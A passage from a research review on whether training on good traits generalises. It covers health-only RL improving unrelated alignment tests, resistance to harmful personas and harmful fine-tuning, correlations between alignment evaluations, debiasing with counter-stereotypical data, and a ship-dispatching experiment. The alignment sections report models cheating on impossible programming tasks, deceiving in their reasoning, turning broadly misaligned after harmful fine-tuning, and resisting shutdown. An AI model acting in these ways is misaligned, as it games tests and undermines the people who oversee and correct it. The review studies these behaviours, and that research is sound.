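For one model, they replaced 5% of the standard data with health conversations only, and again rewarded beneficial behaviour. The conversations resembled ordinary health data for RL. They compared this model with the baseline on 19 tests outside health. It did better on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The mean gain was 11.3 points. The table gives the results they report individually, and higher scores mean better conduct.

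| Test outside health | Baseline | Health-only training | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The other model received trait data from every domain except health and science. On tests of medical and mental-health conversations, it improved about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains, which had beaten the baseline on nine of ten such tests, seven of them significantly.

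Together, these controls make it hard to attribute the gains to overlap in subject between training and testing. Health conversations don't teach a model about programming tests, and rewards for fair negotiation don't teach it how to treat a patient. The programming result is particularly strong evidence that the effect spreads, because the task, the subject and the kind of misconduct all differ from the health conversations. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained on a single kind of harm, but they tested their models on other harmful requests in the same chat format.

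The controls don't remove every similarity between training and testing. The health tests use conversations much like those in training, and HealthBench scores replies with physician-written rubrics. A model trained to satisfy one set of rubrics could learn a style that satisfies others, such as listing uncertainties and ending with safe next steps. In a small RL experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) found the largest gains on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues found especially large gains on factual accuracy and avoiding errors in their health tests, which counts against a purely stylistic explanation.

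A fairly narrow habit might explain why a model stops cheating at programming, though style can't easily explain it. In the honest reply about the turmeric trial, the assistant admits that it can't support its earlier claim, and the honest response to an impossible programming task is to admit that there is no solution. A model that had learned to admit its limits could do well in both cases without becoming more willing to accept shutdown. The researchers acknowledge that training and tests may share such features. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, because they expect a small number of tendencies to affect many kinds of conduct.

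The programming result also needs confirmation from other measures. The researchers used impossible programming tasks again to test how easily a monitor could detect misconduct, this time with the model trained on all twelve domains. Its rate of misconduct was 47.3%, barely below the baseline's 49.7%, although the same model had clearly improved on the main version of the test.

Health may also be an unusually good domain for this purpose. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that its effect on other domains surprised them at first and partly inspired the study. They also say that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data tend to do well on alignment tests. Medical conversations often require honesty, caution and concern for the user together. The study has no matching experiment with only law or only creative writing, so we don't know whether one domain would usually be enough.

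### Resistance to harmful prompts

A model that behaves well by default may still be easy to prompt into behaving badly. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues began conversations with a prompt that gave the model a persona. One prompt described a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident guidance, and another was designed to draw out forbidden replies about mental health. A third described a careful, helpful adviser. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health tests.

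| Prompt | Baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical adviser persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119, a difference of 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). The difference was larger for the mental-health persona, at 0.178. The helpful persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trained model had not simply stopped responding to instructions about its character.

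This test resembles the earlier suggestion to restore cues for the old behaviour after training on good examples. The trained model passed only partly, since the bad adviser still lowered its score by about a quarter. All five tests concern health or mental health, and the trait data included health conversations, so we can't infer from these results whether the model would resist a prompt that cast it as a treacherous AI in a thriller.

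### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. In this test, they compared the trained model with one that had not yet undergone any RL. The table shows how much each score fell after the harmful fine-tuning.

| Test | Model without RL | Model with trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
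| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning made both models give worse medical advice, as intended. The damage outside health was much smaller in the model with trait RL, by an average of 0.26. This is a better result than Tice and colleagues got with documents about AIs. Their small models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on similar medical advice, regardless of which documents they had been trained on.

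But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trait rewards, because the model with trait RL had also gone through a large amount of ordinary RL and the other model had not. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that extensive RL of any kind might make existing good behaviour harder to undo. Fine-tuning their usual baseline on the same medical advice would separate the two explanations, because that model had as much RL but no trait data.

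They interpret the result in terms of personas, and suggest that training can entrench a persona more or less deeply. A few steps of imitation might bring out a good character that later training easily replaces, while RL might fix it more firmly. They warn that the same process could also entrench a bad character, making it difficult to remove.

### Whether the tests measure one disposition

If a single disposition governed a model's conduct, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models with 33 evaluations. They calculated Spearman's correlation for each pair of evaluations. This is 1 when both evaluations rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the mean almost always fell between −0.019 and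 0.029, so the relation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

They also looked for the combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. When they left one evaluation out of the calculation, the combination predicted the models' ranking on that evaluation with a mean correlation of 0.288. Some of this reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to make fewer factual errors. After the researchers adjusted for ability, the mean correlation between evaluations fell to 0.063 and the correlation for predictions fell to 0.165, both still above chance.

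These figures are consistent with a weak tendency common to all the tests, alongside many separate ones. A model's rank on one alignment test is a poor predictor of its rank on another chosen at random. Even the results of two reward hacking tests were not strongly related.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) found a much stronger relation between behaviours across 24 models from nine companies. The mean correlation between the 37 behaviours they scored was 0.540, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Their method probably explains some of the difference, because they tested every behaviour in one framework with the same judge, whose general impression of a model could affect all its scores. Their models also varied more, from those with little safety training to those with a great deal. Petrova and Burden accept that scores might rise together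 because developers train for all the behaviours at once.

Unlike scores for the other behaviours in their data, self-preservation scores were almost unrelated to the general factor, and the slight relation was negative. Self-preservation is central to the stereotype of the treacherous AI, so a developer who improved a model's honesty and fairness couldn't assume that it had also become more willing to accept shutdown.

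Correlations between existing models can't show how training spreads within one model. Rewarding fifteen traits could raise scores on many tests by strengthening one underlying disposition, or several separate habits that the tests measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues left domains out of the training data, but they don't report leaving out traits. A more direct test would reward only truthfulness, in every domain, and then measure corrigibility and fairness. If those improved as much as truthfulness did, a single disposition would be the simpler explanation.

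## Counter-stereotypical examples about social groups

Researchers were altering training text to correct stereotypes about people years before anyone wrote stories about well-behaved AIs. To work, the altered examples must change how a model treats groups such as nurses, engineers or Muslims. An assistant that becomes more honest about its own mistakes won't necessarily treat those groups more fairly.

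### Swapping the words in a sentence

The standard method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a second version of each relevant training sentence with the groups exchanged. For gender, it works like this:

1. Researchers list pairs of terms, such as "he" and "she" or "waiter" and "waitress".
2. A program searches the training text for these terms and finds, for example, "The nurse put down her bag and the doctor thanked her."
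3. The program replaces each term with its partner. The word "her" has two partners, so the program must recognise that the first "her" is a possessive and the second an object. The result is "The nurse put down his bag and the doctor thanked him."
4. The program repairs any remaining grammar. English needs little repair, but in French a lonely singer is either "un chanteur solitaire" or "une chanteuse solitaire", so the article and noun must change together.
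5. The researchers train the model on both versions.

Suppose a text collection has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with female nurses and 10 with male ones. After augmentation, it has 100 of each. A model that learns these proportions will assign equal probability to "his" and "her" after "nurse", and further training on the same text won't make "his" more likely than "her".

The alternative is to train only on anti-stereotype sentences, which in the example means the one about the male nurse but not the one about the female nurse. Each such sentence makes male nurses more probable, even after the model has reached an even balance. If the model just counted sentences, adding 500 about male nurses to 90 about women and 10 about men would give 90 about women and 510 about men. Real models don't count this way, but they can overshoot into the reverse bias if training continues too long.

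### How a stereotype score works

Researchers often measure the result with two collections of English sentences. Each item in the first, CrowS-Pairs, is a pair of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, much like the two versions of the nurse sentence. The researchers check which sentence the model considers more probable, then calculate

stereotype score = 100 × (pairs where the stereotyped sentence is more probable) / (all pairs)

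*ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 62.86% for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the 105 pairs about religion, which means GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66 of them. The ideal score is 50%.

StereoSet, the second collection, adds a meaningless sentence to each item. An item might contain "The nurse on the ward is a woman", "The nurse on the ward is a man" and "The nurse on the ward is a sandwich". The stereotype score compares the first two. A model that could no longer process English could get a perfect stereotype score by choosing at random, so a separate language modelling score measures how often the model ranks a meaningful sentence above the meaningless one.

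The stereotype score is a rough measure. With 105 pairs, a model with no real preference would typically score about 5 points above or below 50% by chance. The score also doesn't measure how strong each preference is. A model would score 50% if it rated the stereotyped sentence 99 times as probable in half the pairs and the other sentence 99 times as probable in the rest. A model that rated the two sentences in every pair almost equally probable could also score 50%.

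The ideal of 50% is open to question. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some associations are ordinary knowledge, such as that Christians are more likely to be found in a church. Swapping religious terms in a sentence about a church service would make the sentence false without making it fairer.

### Training on anti-stereotype sentences alone

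Han and colleagues had ChatGPT write sets of 500 anti-stereotype sentences. Some sets targeted gender, race or religion, while others covered any stereotype. They trained only small layers added to each model and left its original weights unchanged. They compared their results with those of earlier researchers who had applied counterfactual augmentation to a fifth of English Wikipedia. The table gives GPT-2's stereotype scores for race.

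| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.69% | 58.90% |
| Wikipedia with swapped terms | 61.28% | 57.77% |
| 500 sentences about race | 55.04% | 47.35% |
| 500 sentences about any stereotype | 58.79% | 53.41% |

The 500 sentences about race had a much larger effect than the Wikipedia text, but they pushed the StereoSet score below 50%, meaning the model now preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence slightly more often than the stereotyped one. This is still an improvement, since the score went from 8.90 points above the ideal to 2.65 below it. Han and colleagues report the change as a fall of 19.61% from the original score, but by that measure a model that always preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence would have improved by 100%.

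Other debiasing methods can overshoot further. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) calls the problem "excessive debiasing" and reports that most of the methods it compared ended further from 50% than its own. One of these methods, BiasEdit, changes a model's weights directly. It lowered Mistral-7B's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 54.72% to 41.49%, leaving the model more biased than before, but in the opposite direction.

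Han and colleagues' tests were also close to their training data. They rearranged each training sentence for GPT-2 so that it ended with the attribute, and the sentences in a StereoSet item differ only in their attribute word. The targeted sets named many of the same social groups as the test. The researchers found no sign that ChatGPT had copied the test sentences, but their results mostly concern sentences and groups similar to those in the training data.

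In three other models, the sentences about religion reduced religious bias by an average of only 0.7%, while the general sentences reduced it by 7.2%. This difference is hard to explain by the message of the sentences. The general sentences included a cheerleader who excels at calculus and a skateboarder who loves classical music, so perhaps the models learned to expect surprising people of every kind. But some of the sentences merely praise a group, such as one that calls the Scottish community a beacon of innovation, and the models might also have learned that sentences about groups tend to be flattering. Han and colleagues did not train a control model on 500 stereotyped or neutral sentences, which would help separate these explanations.

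Counterfactual augmentation has also given uneven results. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, it lowered Llama-2's gender score on StereoSet from 70.60% to 64.03% but raised its race score from 63.00% to 67.24%. Training on balanced text can still leave a model biased, because the added text is small compared with the data the model was already trained on.

### Early evidence that a good score can mislead

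In one of the first attempts to correct such bias, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The carpenter called the nurse because she had cut her hand." The programs made more mistakes when the right answer went against the stereotype, as it does here, where "she" is the carpenter. The gap on WinoBias disappeared when Zhao and colleagues combined gender-swapped training text with debiased word representations.

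In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg examined word representations, which are lists of numbers, that other researchers had adjusted so that words like "nurse" were no longer closer to "she" than to "he". They found that "nurse" was still close to other stereotypically female jobs such as "receptionist". A simple program could recover the old bias from these groupings, although the standard measure showed little of it.

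Two later studies compared bias inside a model with bias in its use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no reliable relation between the two kinds of bias (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2021). Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the bias of a pretrained model before fine-tuning it for tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022). This did little to make the resulting classifiers fairer, because their bias depended more on the fine-tuning data.

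These experiments used older systems that needed separate training for each task. A modern assistant can write a reference letter without further training, so counter-stereotypical training might affect the letter more directly. The studies are still a good reason to test the letter itself rather than infer its fairness from a stereotype score.

### Transfer to other benchmarks and other groups

Recent methods often transfer well between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) use anti-stereotype text without training the model to imitate it. They compare a model's internal activity on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text, calculate the average difference, and add that difference to the model's activity whenever it answers. When they derived the difference from StereoSet and tested two models on CrowS-Pairs, all six scores for gender, race and religion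 ended within 2.5 points of 50%, including the religion score of Llama 3 8B, which had started at 74.29%.

The CrowS-Pairs result shows that the method doesn't depend on the particular sentences in StereoSet. But CrowS-Pairs also compares the probabilities a model assigns to two similar sentences, so it tests new items in the same format. A model could have balanced scores on both collections and still write very different letters for men and women.

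Lan and colleagues tested a different kind of spread, from some social groups to others. Their method resembles counterfactual augmentation, but the model doesn't learn to imitate the swapped sentences. The researchers first give it prompts about people in everyday settings to find out which groups it associates with them. They then create sets of prompts that are identical except for the group, and train the model to predict the same next words for every prompt in a set. If p₁ to pₙ are its predictions for the n prompts and m is their average, training reduces

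(1/n) × [D(p₁, m) + D(p₂, m) + … + D(pₙ, m)]

where D measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The sum is zero when the group makes no difference to the predictions.

They trained on gender and race only. The table gives the CrowS-Pairs scores of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words.

| Category | Trained on? | Before | After | Closer to 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
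| Gender | Yes | 58.01% | 50.00% | Yes |
| Race | Yes | 58.12% | 47.48% | Yes |
| Religion | No | 71.39% | 43.81% | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | No | 67.92% | 45.24% | Yes |
| Socioeconomic status | No | 59.93% | 54.07% | Yes |
| Physical appearance | No | 63.46% | 58.73% | Yes |
| Disability | No | 61.68% | 58.33% | Yes |
| Nationality | No | 62.94% | 64.15% | No |
| Age | No | 55.23% | 63.22% | No |

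Across five English and French models, scores moved closer to 50% about as often for untrained categories (26 of 35) as for the trained ones, gender and race (7 of 10). Lan and colleagues suggest that different social biases are connected inside the model.

However, some scores worsened considerably. One French model's disability score rose from 62.12% to 77.27%, and another model's sexual orientation score rose from 47.62% to 65.48%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the categories can be small, in which case some of the improvements may be too.

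Benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same category of bias. Lan and colleagues include a baseline built on text from ChatGPT, which improved BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 58.01% to 51.68% but worsened its gender score on StereoSet from 60.28% to 71.80%. Testing on CrowS-Pairs alone would have made the baseline look successful.

Islam and colleagues offer some evidence for a shared mechanism. They identified attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between words) that promoted particular national stereotypes. Switching off the heads they found using five stereotypes also reduced others, such as the idea that Americans are overweight. But the effect may not be very specific to these heads. In one comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a group of them lowered the average strength of stereotypes from 1.49 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, while switching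 off the same number of random heads lowered it to 1.22.

### Training on replies that correct a stereotype

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of counter-stereotypical training across formats. It adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the person recognises a stereotype, imagines someone who defies it, and adds concrete details about that person. For example, a reply to the claim that women are too emotional to lead might describe how Jacinda Ardern led New Zealand through major crises. Others include taking the stereotyped person's perspective and recalling a good experience with a member of the group.

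The researchers fine-tuned three models on 500 such replies mixed with 100 ordinary examples. They then tested the models on sentence pairs, multiple-choice questions and pronouns, none of which resemble a worked reply to a prejudiced remark. They measured bias as the distance from the ideal score, so a model that overshot the ideal also counted as biased.

Training alone produced a fairly small, inconsistent improvement. The models improved much more when they answered and then revised the answer using one of the five techniques. This revision step worked well even in models without the extra training. The models could evidently apply the techniques when prompted, but the training had not made them do so reliably by default.

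In a run where all the examples concerned gender, measured bias also fell for other groups, by up to 14.8%. All five techniques gave similar results, so the effect didn't depend much on using counter-stereotypical people. The replies all contained reasoning that identified and overcame a stereotype, which may have mattered more than the particular counterexample.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have become better at producing "benchmark-shaped output" without processing social information differently. In their main comparison, the model chooses from fixed options. They also tested how the model continues short passages, but did not test dialogue or agentic tasks.

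Researchers' labels for their tests can obscure this gap. *Open-DeBias* (2025) presents a method for fairer question answering and also tests it on CrowS-Pairs, which it describes as "open-ended sentence ranking". The format changes from answering questions to ranking sentences, but the model still chooses between sentences that someone else has written, so the result can't show how it would describe a person in its own words.

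### An image model trained on one template

An experiment with images shows more clearly how a correction can weaken as prompts change. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) worked with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, using one template, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", with 1,000 occupations. During training, the model generated batches of pictures, a classifier estimated the gender and race of each face, and the model was adjusted to bring each batch closer to equal numbers from each group. The model therefore learned from corrections to its own pictures, much as in RL, rather than from a set of counter-stereotypical examples.

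They measured bias as the average difference between the groups' shares of the pictures:

bias = average of |share of group i − share of group j| over all pairs of groups

If 80% of the pictures generated from a prompt for a bartender show men and 20% show women, the gender bias is 0.6. For the experiment's four racial groups, the measure ranges from 0, when all groups have equal shares, to 0.5, when every picture shows the same group. The table gives the results for race after training on gender and race together. None of the occupations in the first row appeared in training.

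| Test prompts | Before | After | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training template, new occupations | 0.42 | 0.09 | 79% |
| Similar template, two people | 0.45 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Similar template, three people | 0.44 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 40 ordinary prompts | 0.39 | 0.30 | 23% |

The ordinary prompts came from a public collection of image captions. They included requests for an oil painting of a philosopher reading and for a bartender mixing a mint julep at a named hotel. Shen and colleagues correctly conclude that the effect generalises to such prompts, but most of the racial bias remained.

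The results for gender are similar. Bias fell from 0.67 to 0.16 on prompts that used the training template, and was 0.32 on ordinary prompts after training. The published starting value for ordinary prompts is 1.60, which must be a misprint because the measure can't exceed 1 for two groups. If the correct value is 0.60, training removed about 47% of the gender bias on ordinary prompts, compared with 76% on prompts that used the template.

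Distance from the training template may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also tried adding 150 prompts with varied styles and contexts to the training data, along with prompts about sports and personal descriptions. On 19 new prompts with style and context, racial bias fell from 0.37 to 0.19, a reduction of 49%. Bias on these prompts therefore seems harder to correct even when the model has trained on similar ones. Still, the reduction was about twice that of the model trained only on the template, although the test prompts differed.

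When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the part of the model that draws the picture, it sometimes learned to make faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked like the other to people. This reduced the measured bias without a corresponding change in what a viewer would see. The researchers recommend fine-tuning the part that interprets the prompt instead.

### Stories, hiring and reference letters

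A comparable test for language models would train on sentences about nurses and engineers, then examine texts and decisions in which stereotypes affect people. The best evidence that the effects of training can spread this far comes from harmful examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real professional biographies mixed with 5% to 50% machine-written ones that contained gender stereotypes. They then asked the model to recommend salaries and choose job candidates, neither of which involves writing or classifying a biography.

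Recommended salaries rose for both men and women, but almost every kind of stereotyped text raised them more for men, so the gap widened. The choice of candidates also changed, with a larger increase for Spanish men than for Spanish women. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on survey questions mixed with biased text and had them write stories. With 20% or 50% biased text, stories about Arabic culture used noticeably more negative adjectives, while those about Spanish culture used fewer.

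As a control, Li, Chen and colleagues also trained models on machine-written biographies without any gender cues, and these models produced the largest disparities in hiring. They attribute this to a lack of gender balance in the generated text. Whatever the cause, a difference in hiring after training on machine-written biographies can't be put down to explicit stereotypes alone. The same caution would apply to an improvement after training on counter-stereotypical biographies.

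Counter-stereotypical examples may also generalise less easily than stereotypical ones, because they have to weaken an association from pretraining instead of reinforcing it. Jose and Stastny suspected a similar difficulty with their documents about reward hacking.

Some studies test debiased models on free text, but use debiasing examples of the same genre as the test. Islam and colleagues asked models to write in 18 different ways about people from various countries, and had a judge rate each text for stereotypes from 0 to 3. On 45 stereotypes that the debiasing had not targeted, the average rating for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.45 to 0.17 with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and to 0.03 with both the instruction and the debiasing. This debiasing was derived from varied short passages that resembled the test. The researchers did not test whether the version derived from StereoSet's sentence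 pairs would improve longer writing.

Lan and colleagues give a small example of how a model's bias score and the text it writes can differ. Their training lowered Llama-2's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 67.60% to 55.64%. Before training, the model continued a sentence about a Black man's Sunday with a story in which a white police officer kills him. After training, it wrote that the man was in a coma on life support following a serious accident. Lan and colleagues regard this as progress because the violence no longer comes from another person. Few readers would call the second story free of the old association, though this is only a single pair of samples.

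Researchers working on hiring have mostly trained models on the hiring task itself. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, used RL to reduce the effect of biased language on a system that makes recommendations for a hiring platform. They rewarded measured improvements in that system. This is a sensible way to make one product fairer, but it doesn't test whether examples from other tasks would have helped.

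Putting counter-stereotypical material in the prompt isn't a reliable substitute for training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several prompts meant to reduce bias, including anti-stereotype ones, and found that none worked consistently across models to stop existing biases from carrying over.

The missing experiment would train a model on counter-stereotypical examples in one genre and measure its decisions or letters in another. Researchers could train each copy of a model on one of four kinds of text: sentences in both gendered versions, anti-stereotype sentences alone, stereotyped sentences alone, or unrelated text. They would then give every copy the same CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and ask for a reference letter and a hiring decision.

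The two letters for each CV should be equally strong and the two decisions should match, so this test doesn't need an ideal score of 50%. If the differences between the names shrank only in the copies trained on balanced or anti-stereotype text, the message of the examples would have generalised to a new genre. If the stereotype scores improved but the letters did not, the model would have learned mainly which of two sentences to prefer.

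## How much data is needed and how long the change lasts

Experiments with counter-stereotypical training examples have so far used between 500 sentences and several million documents, and the larger collections didn't always have larger effects. Deciding how many examples to write is difficult partly because "amount" can mean at least four things.

The amount of training data can be measured by total tokens, distinct examples, share of the training mix, and variety. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 stories about AIs that accept shutdown, each 500 tokens long, and trains a model on them twice, mixed with 9 million tokens of web pages. The stories supply a million tokens, or 10% of the training mix, but only 1,000 distinct examples. If they all share one plot and differ only in a detail such as a ship's name, training on them is in effect training on one story 2,000 times.

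These four quantities can change separately. Training on the same examples a third time adds tokens but no new examples. Removing half of the web pages raises the stories' share of the training data, even though the stories stay the same. A study that reports only one of the four can make its data look larger or smaller than it was.

### Eighty questions and answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) made an early and influential claim that very little data is enough to change a model's behaviour, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They worked with GPT-3, a family of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. They first wrote down how the model should respond on eight sensitive subjects. On injustice, for example, it should oppose harmful stereotypes about social groups,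 and on human characteristics it should treat beauty as subjective.

They then fine-tuned each model on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly. The answers were between 40 and 340 words long, so together they came to at most about 27,000 words.

Solaiman and Dennison asked the models 40 new questions, five on each subject. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models did significantly better on all eight subjects, and larger models improved more. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political opinion, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism.

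Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. But the training and test questions had the same format. Solaiman and Dennison also tried a different format, in which the models completed phrases such as "She was very", and compared the most common descriptive words. For women, these included "Mom" and a slur in the original models, and "Independent" but also "Tomboy" in the fine-tuned ones. Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. Looking only at the most common words gives a very rough measure of whether the change carried over to the new format.

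The comparison model doesn't fully isolate the effect of the values either. It was trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, none of which answered a question. The 80 answers taught GPT-3 both a position and a calm, impersonal style of answering questions. When asked when to propose marriage, the original model began like an advice columnist and dwelt on the price of the ring. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a control that would separate the two effects, a model trained on answers in the same style that take opposite positions.

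The figure of 80 examples has a narrower basis than its reputation suggests. In small trials with the largest model, punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These mainly measure format, so they show how many examples the model needed to learn to write a proper answer. Changing its values might take more or fewer.

Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its pretraining. If so, the 80 examples selected a viewpoint that it could already express. The 200 harmless samples that restored a misaligned GPT-4o probably worked in the same way. A few dozen other examples might then select the opposite viewpoint, but their PALMS experiments didn't test the model after further training.

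### Dispatching ships by charter or by price

Baines and colleagues built their ship-dispatching task to test how well a trained motive withstands later examples. The task is set in an invented sea-trading world, which reduces the influence of the model's existing beliefs. An AI clerk receives a list of trading runs and the crews that have bid for them, and assigns a crew to each run.

The clerk can follow either of two rules. Under the profit rule, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total price. The other rule, the charter, does not mention price. A crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest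 registry number.

In one training example, a run needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. Five crews bid, but only one of them, Kest, has enough skill. Kest charges 40 coins to start, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty:

40 + (3 × 5 × 20) + 65 = 405 coins

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510. Both rules therefore lead to Kest, and this example gives a model no evidence of which one the clerk was following. If Uvara charged 5 coins per sailor per day instead of 15, its price would fall to 360 and the rules would conflict.

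The researchers trained the models in three stages. The first stage used documents about either AI clerks who follow the charter or clerks who maximise profit, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Control models received only ordinary text at this stage. The second stage used 100 million tokens of general chats to teach all the models to be assistants, and the third used 8,192 examples like the one above to teach them the task. The researchers varied the amount of document text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and used models with up to 110 billion parameters.

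### More documents against 164 examples

When the task examples fitted both rules, the documents determined which rule most models followed. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the rules conflicted and the clerk chose the cheaper crew. They give the size of this set as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the number of examples is more reliable. The table shows how often each model followed the charter in new cases where the rules conflicted.

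| Model | Tokens of charter documents | Task examples fit both rules | Control | 2% of examples favour profit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
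| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 1 billion | 89% | None trained | 17% | None trained |

More documents helped up to a point, but the effect of a given number of tokens depended on the model. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a million tokens had no visible effect, while 50 million had a large one. In the largest model, going from 190 million to a billion tokens made no difference when the task examples fitted both rules. A 4-billion-parameter model didn't respond to the documents at any amount tried.

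Extra documents did little against the conflicting examples. After training on a billion tokens of documents, the largest model followed the charter 17% of the time, only 4 points more than after training on a fifth as many. That difference may be chance, because each result comes from a single training run. The 27-billion-parameter controls, which were trained on nothing about dispatching before the task, ranged from 26% to 43% depending on how much ordinary text they had been trained on. Each percentage is based on 3,000 decisions, so variation between runs adds much more uncertainty than the limited number of test cases.

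The 164 examples mattered more than their 2% share suggests, which helps explain how they could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules equally well, so these were the only task examples that could teach the model which rule to prefer, and all of them favoured profit. They were also in exactly the format of the test, whereas the documents were memos, articles and posts. Even without any charter documents, the same number of examples favouring the charter raised the largest control model from 37% to 77%.

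This may also explain why 2% contrary replies did less damage in the honeypot experiment with Qwen2.5 described earlier, where the other 98% demonstrated the desired behaviour instead of being neutral. The damage may depend on the share of contrary examples among those relevant to the choice, which a developer can't tell from the size of the training mix.

The documents also lost most of their effect in a version with balanced evidence, where 10% of the task examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. If the model had simply added up the evidence, the two sets of examples would have cancelled out and the documents would have determined its behaviour.

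### Measuring how much of an effect remains

A fall from 90% to 13% combines two things, because the conflicting examples also changed models that had read no charter documents. To separate them, we can compare the gap between trained and control models before and after the change:

share kept = (T₂ − C₂) / (T₁ − C₁)

T is the trained model's rate and C is the control's. The number 1 marks the original examples and 2 marks the altered ones. For the largest model, the ratio is (13 − 5) / (90 − 37), or about 15%. For the two smaller models with the most documents, it is close to zero or negative.

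The same calculation gives a different result for models that read documents about profit. With examples that fitted both rules, the largest such model chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time, compared with 55% for its control. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the rates were 46% and 9%. The model's rate halved, but the gap stayed at 37 points, so the documents' effect did not shrink. These later figures are less precise because about a tenth of the answers from both models were unreadable.

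Profit may have had an advantage because it was closer to what the models did anyway. Without documents, most of the control models favoured the cheaper crew, so documents about the charter had to counter that tendency. But the smaller models trained on documents about profit lost most or all of their advantage, so the evidence for this explanation comes largely from one run of one model.

The 164 conflicting examples also restored the largest charter-trained model's sensitivity to price. After training on them, it chose the charter's crew much less often as that crew's extra cost grew, whereas after examples that fitted both rules, it kept choosing that crew even as the price rose. In a test with the 27-billion-parameter charter-trained model, giving it the full rules produced a significant improvement, but reminding it to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter by name did not.

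None of this showed up in conversation. The two versions of the largest model did about equally well even on a quiz with 14 questions on each charter rule.

### Rules that the task examples left out

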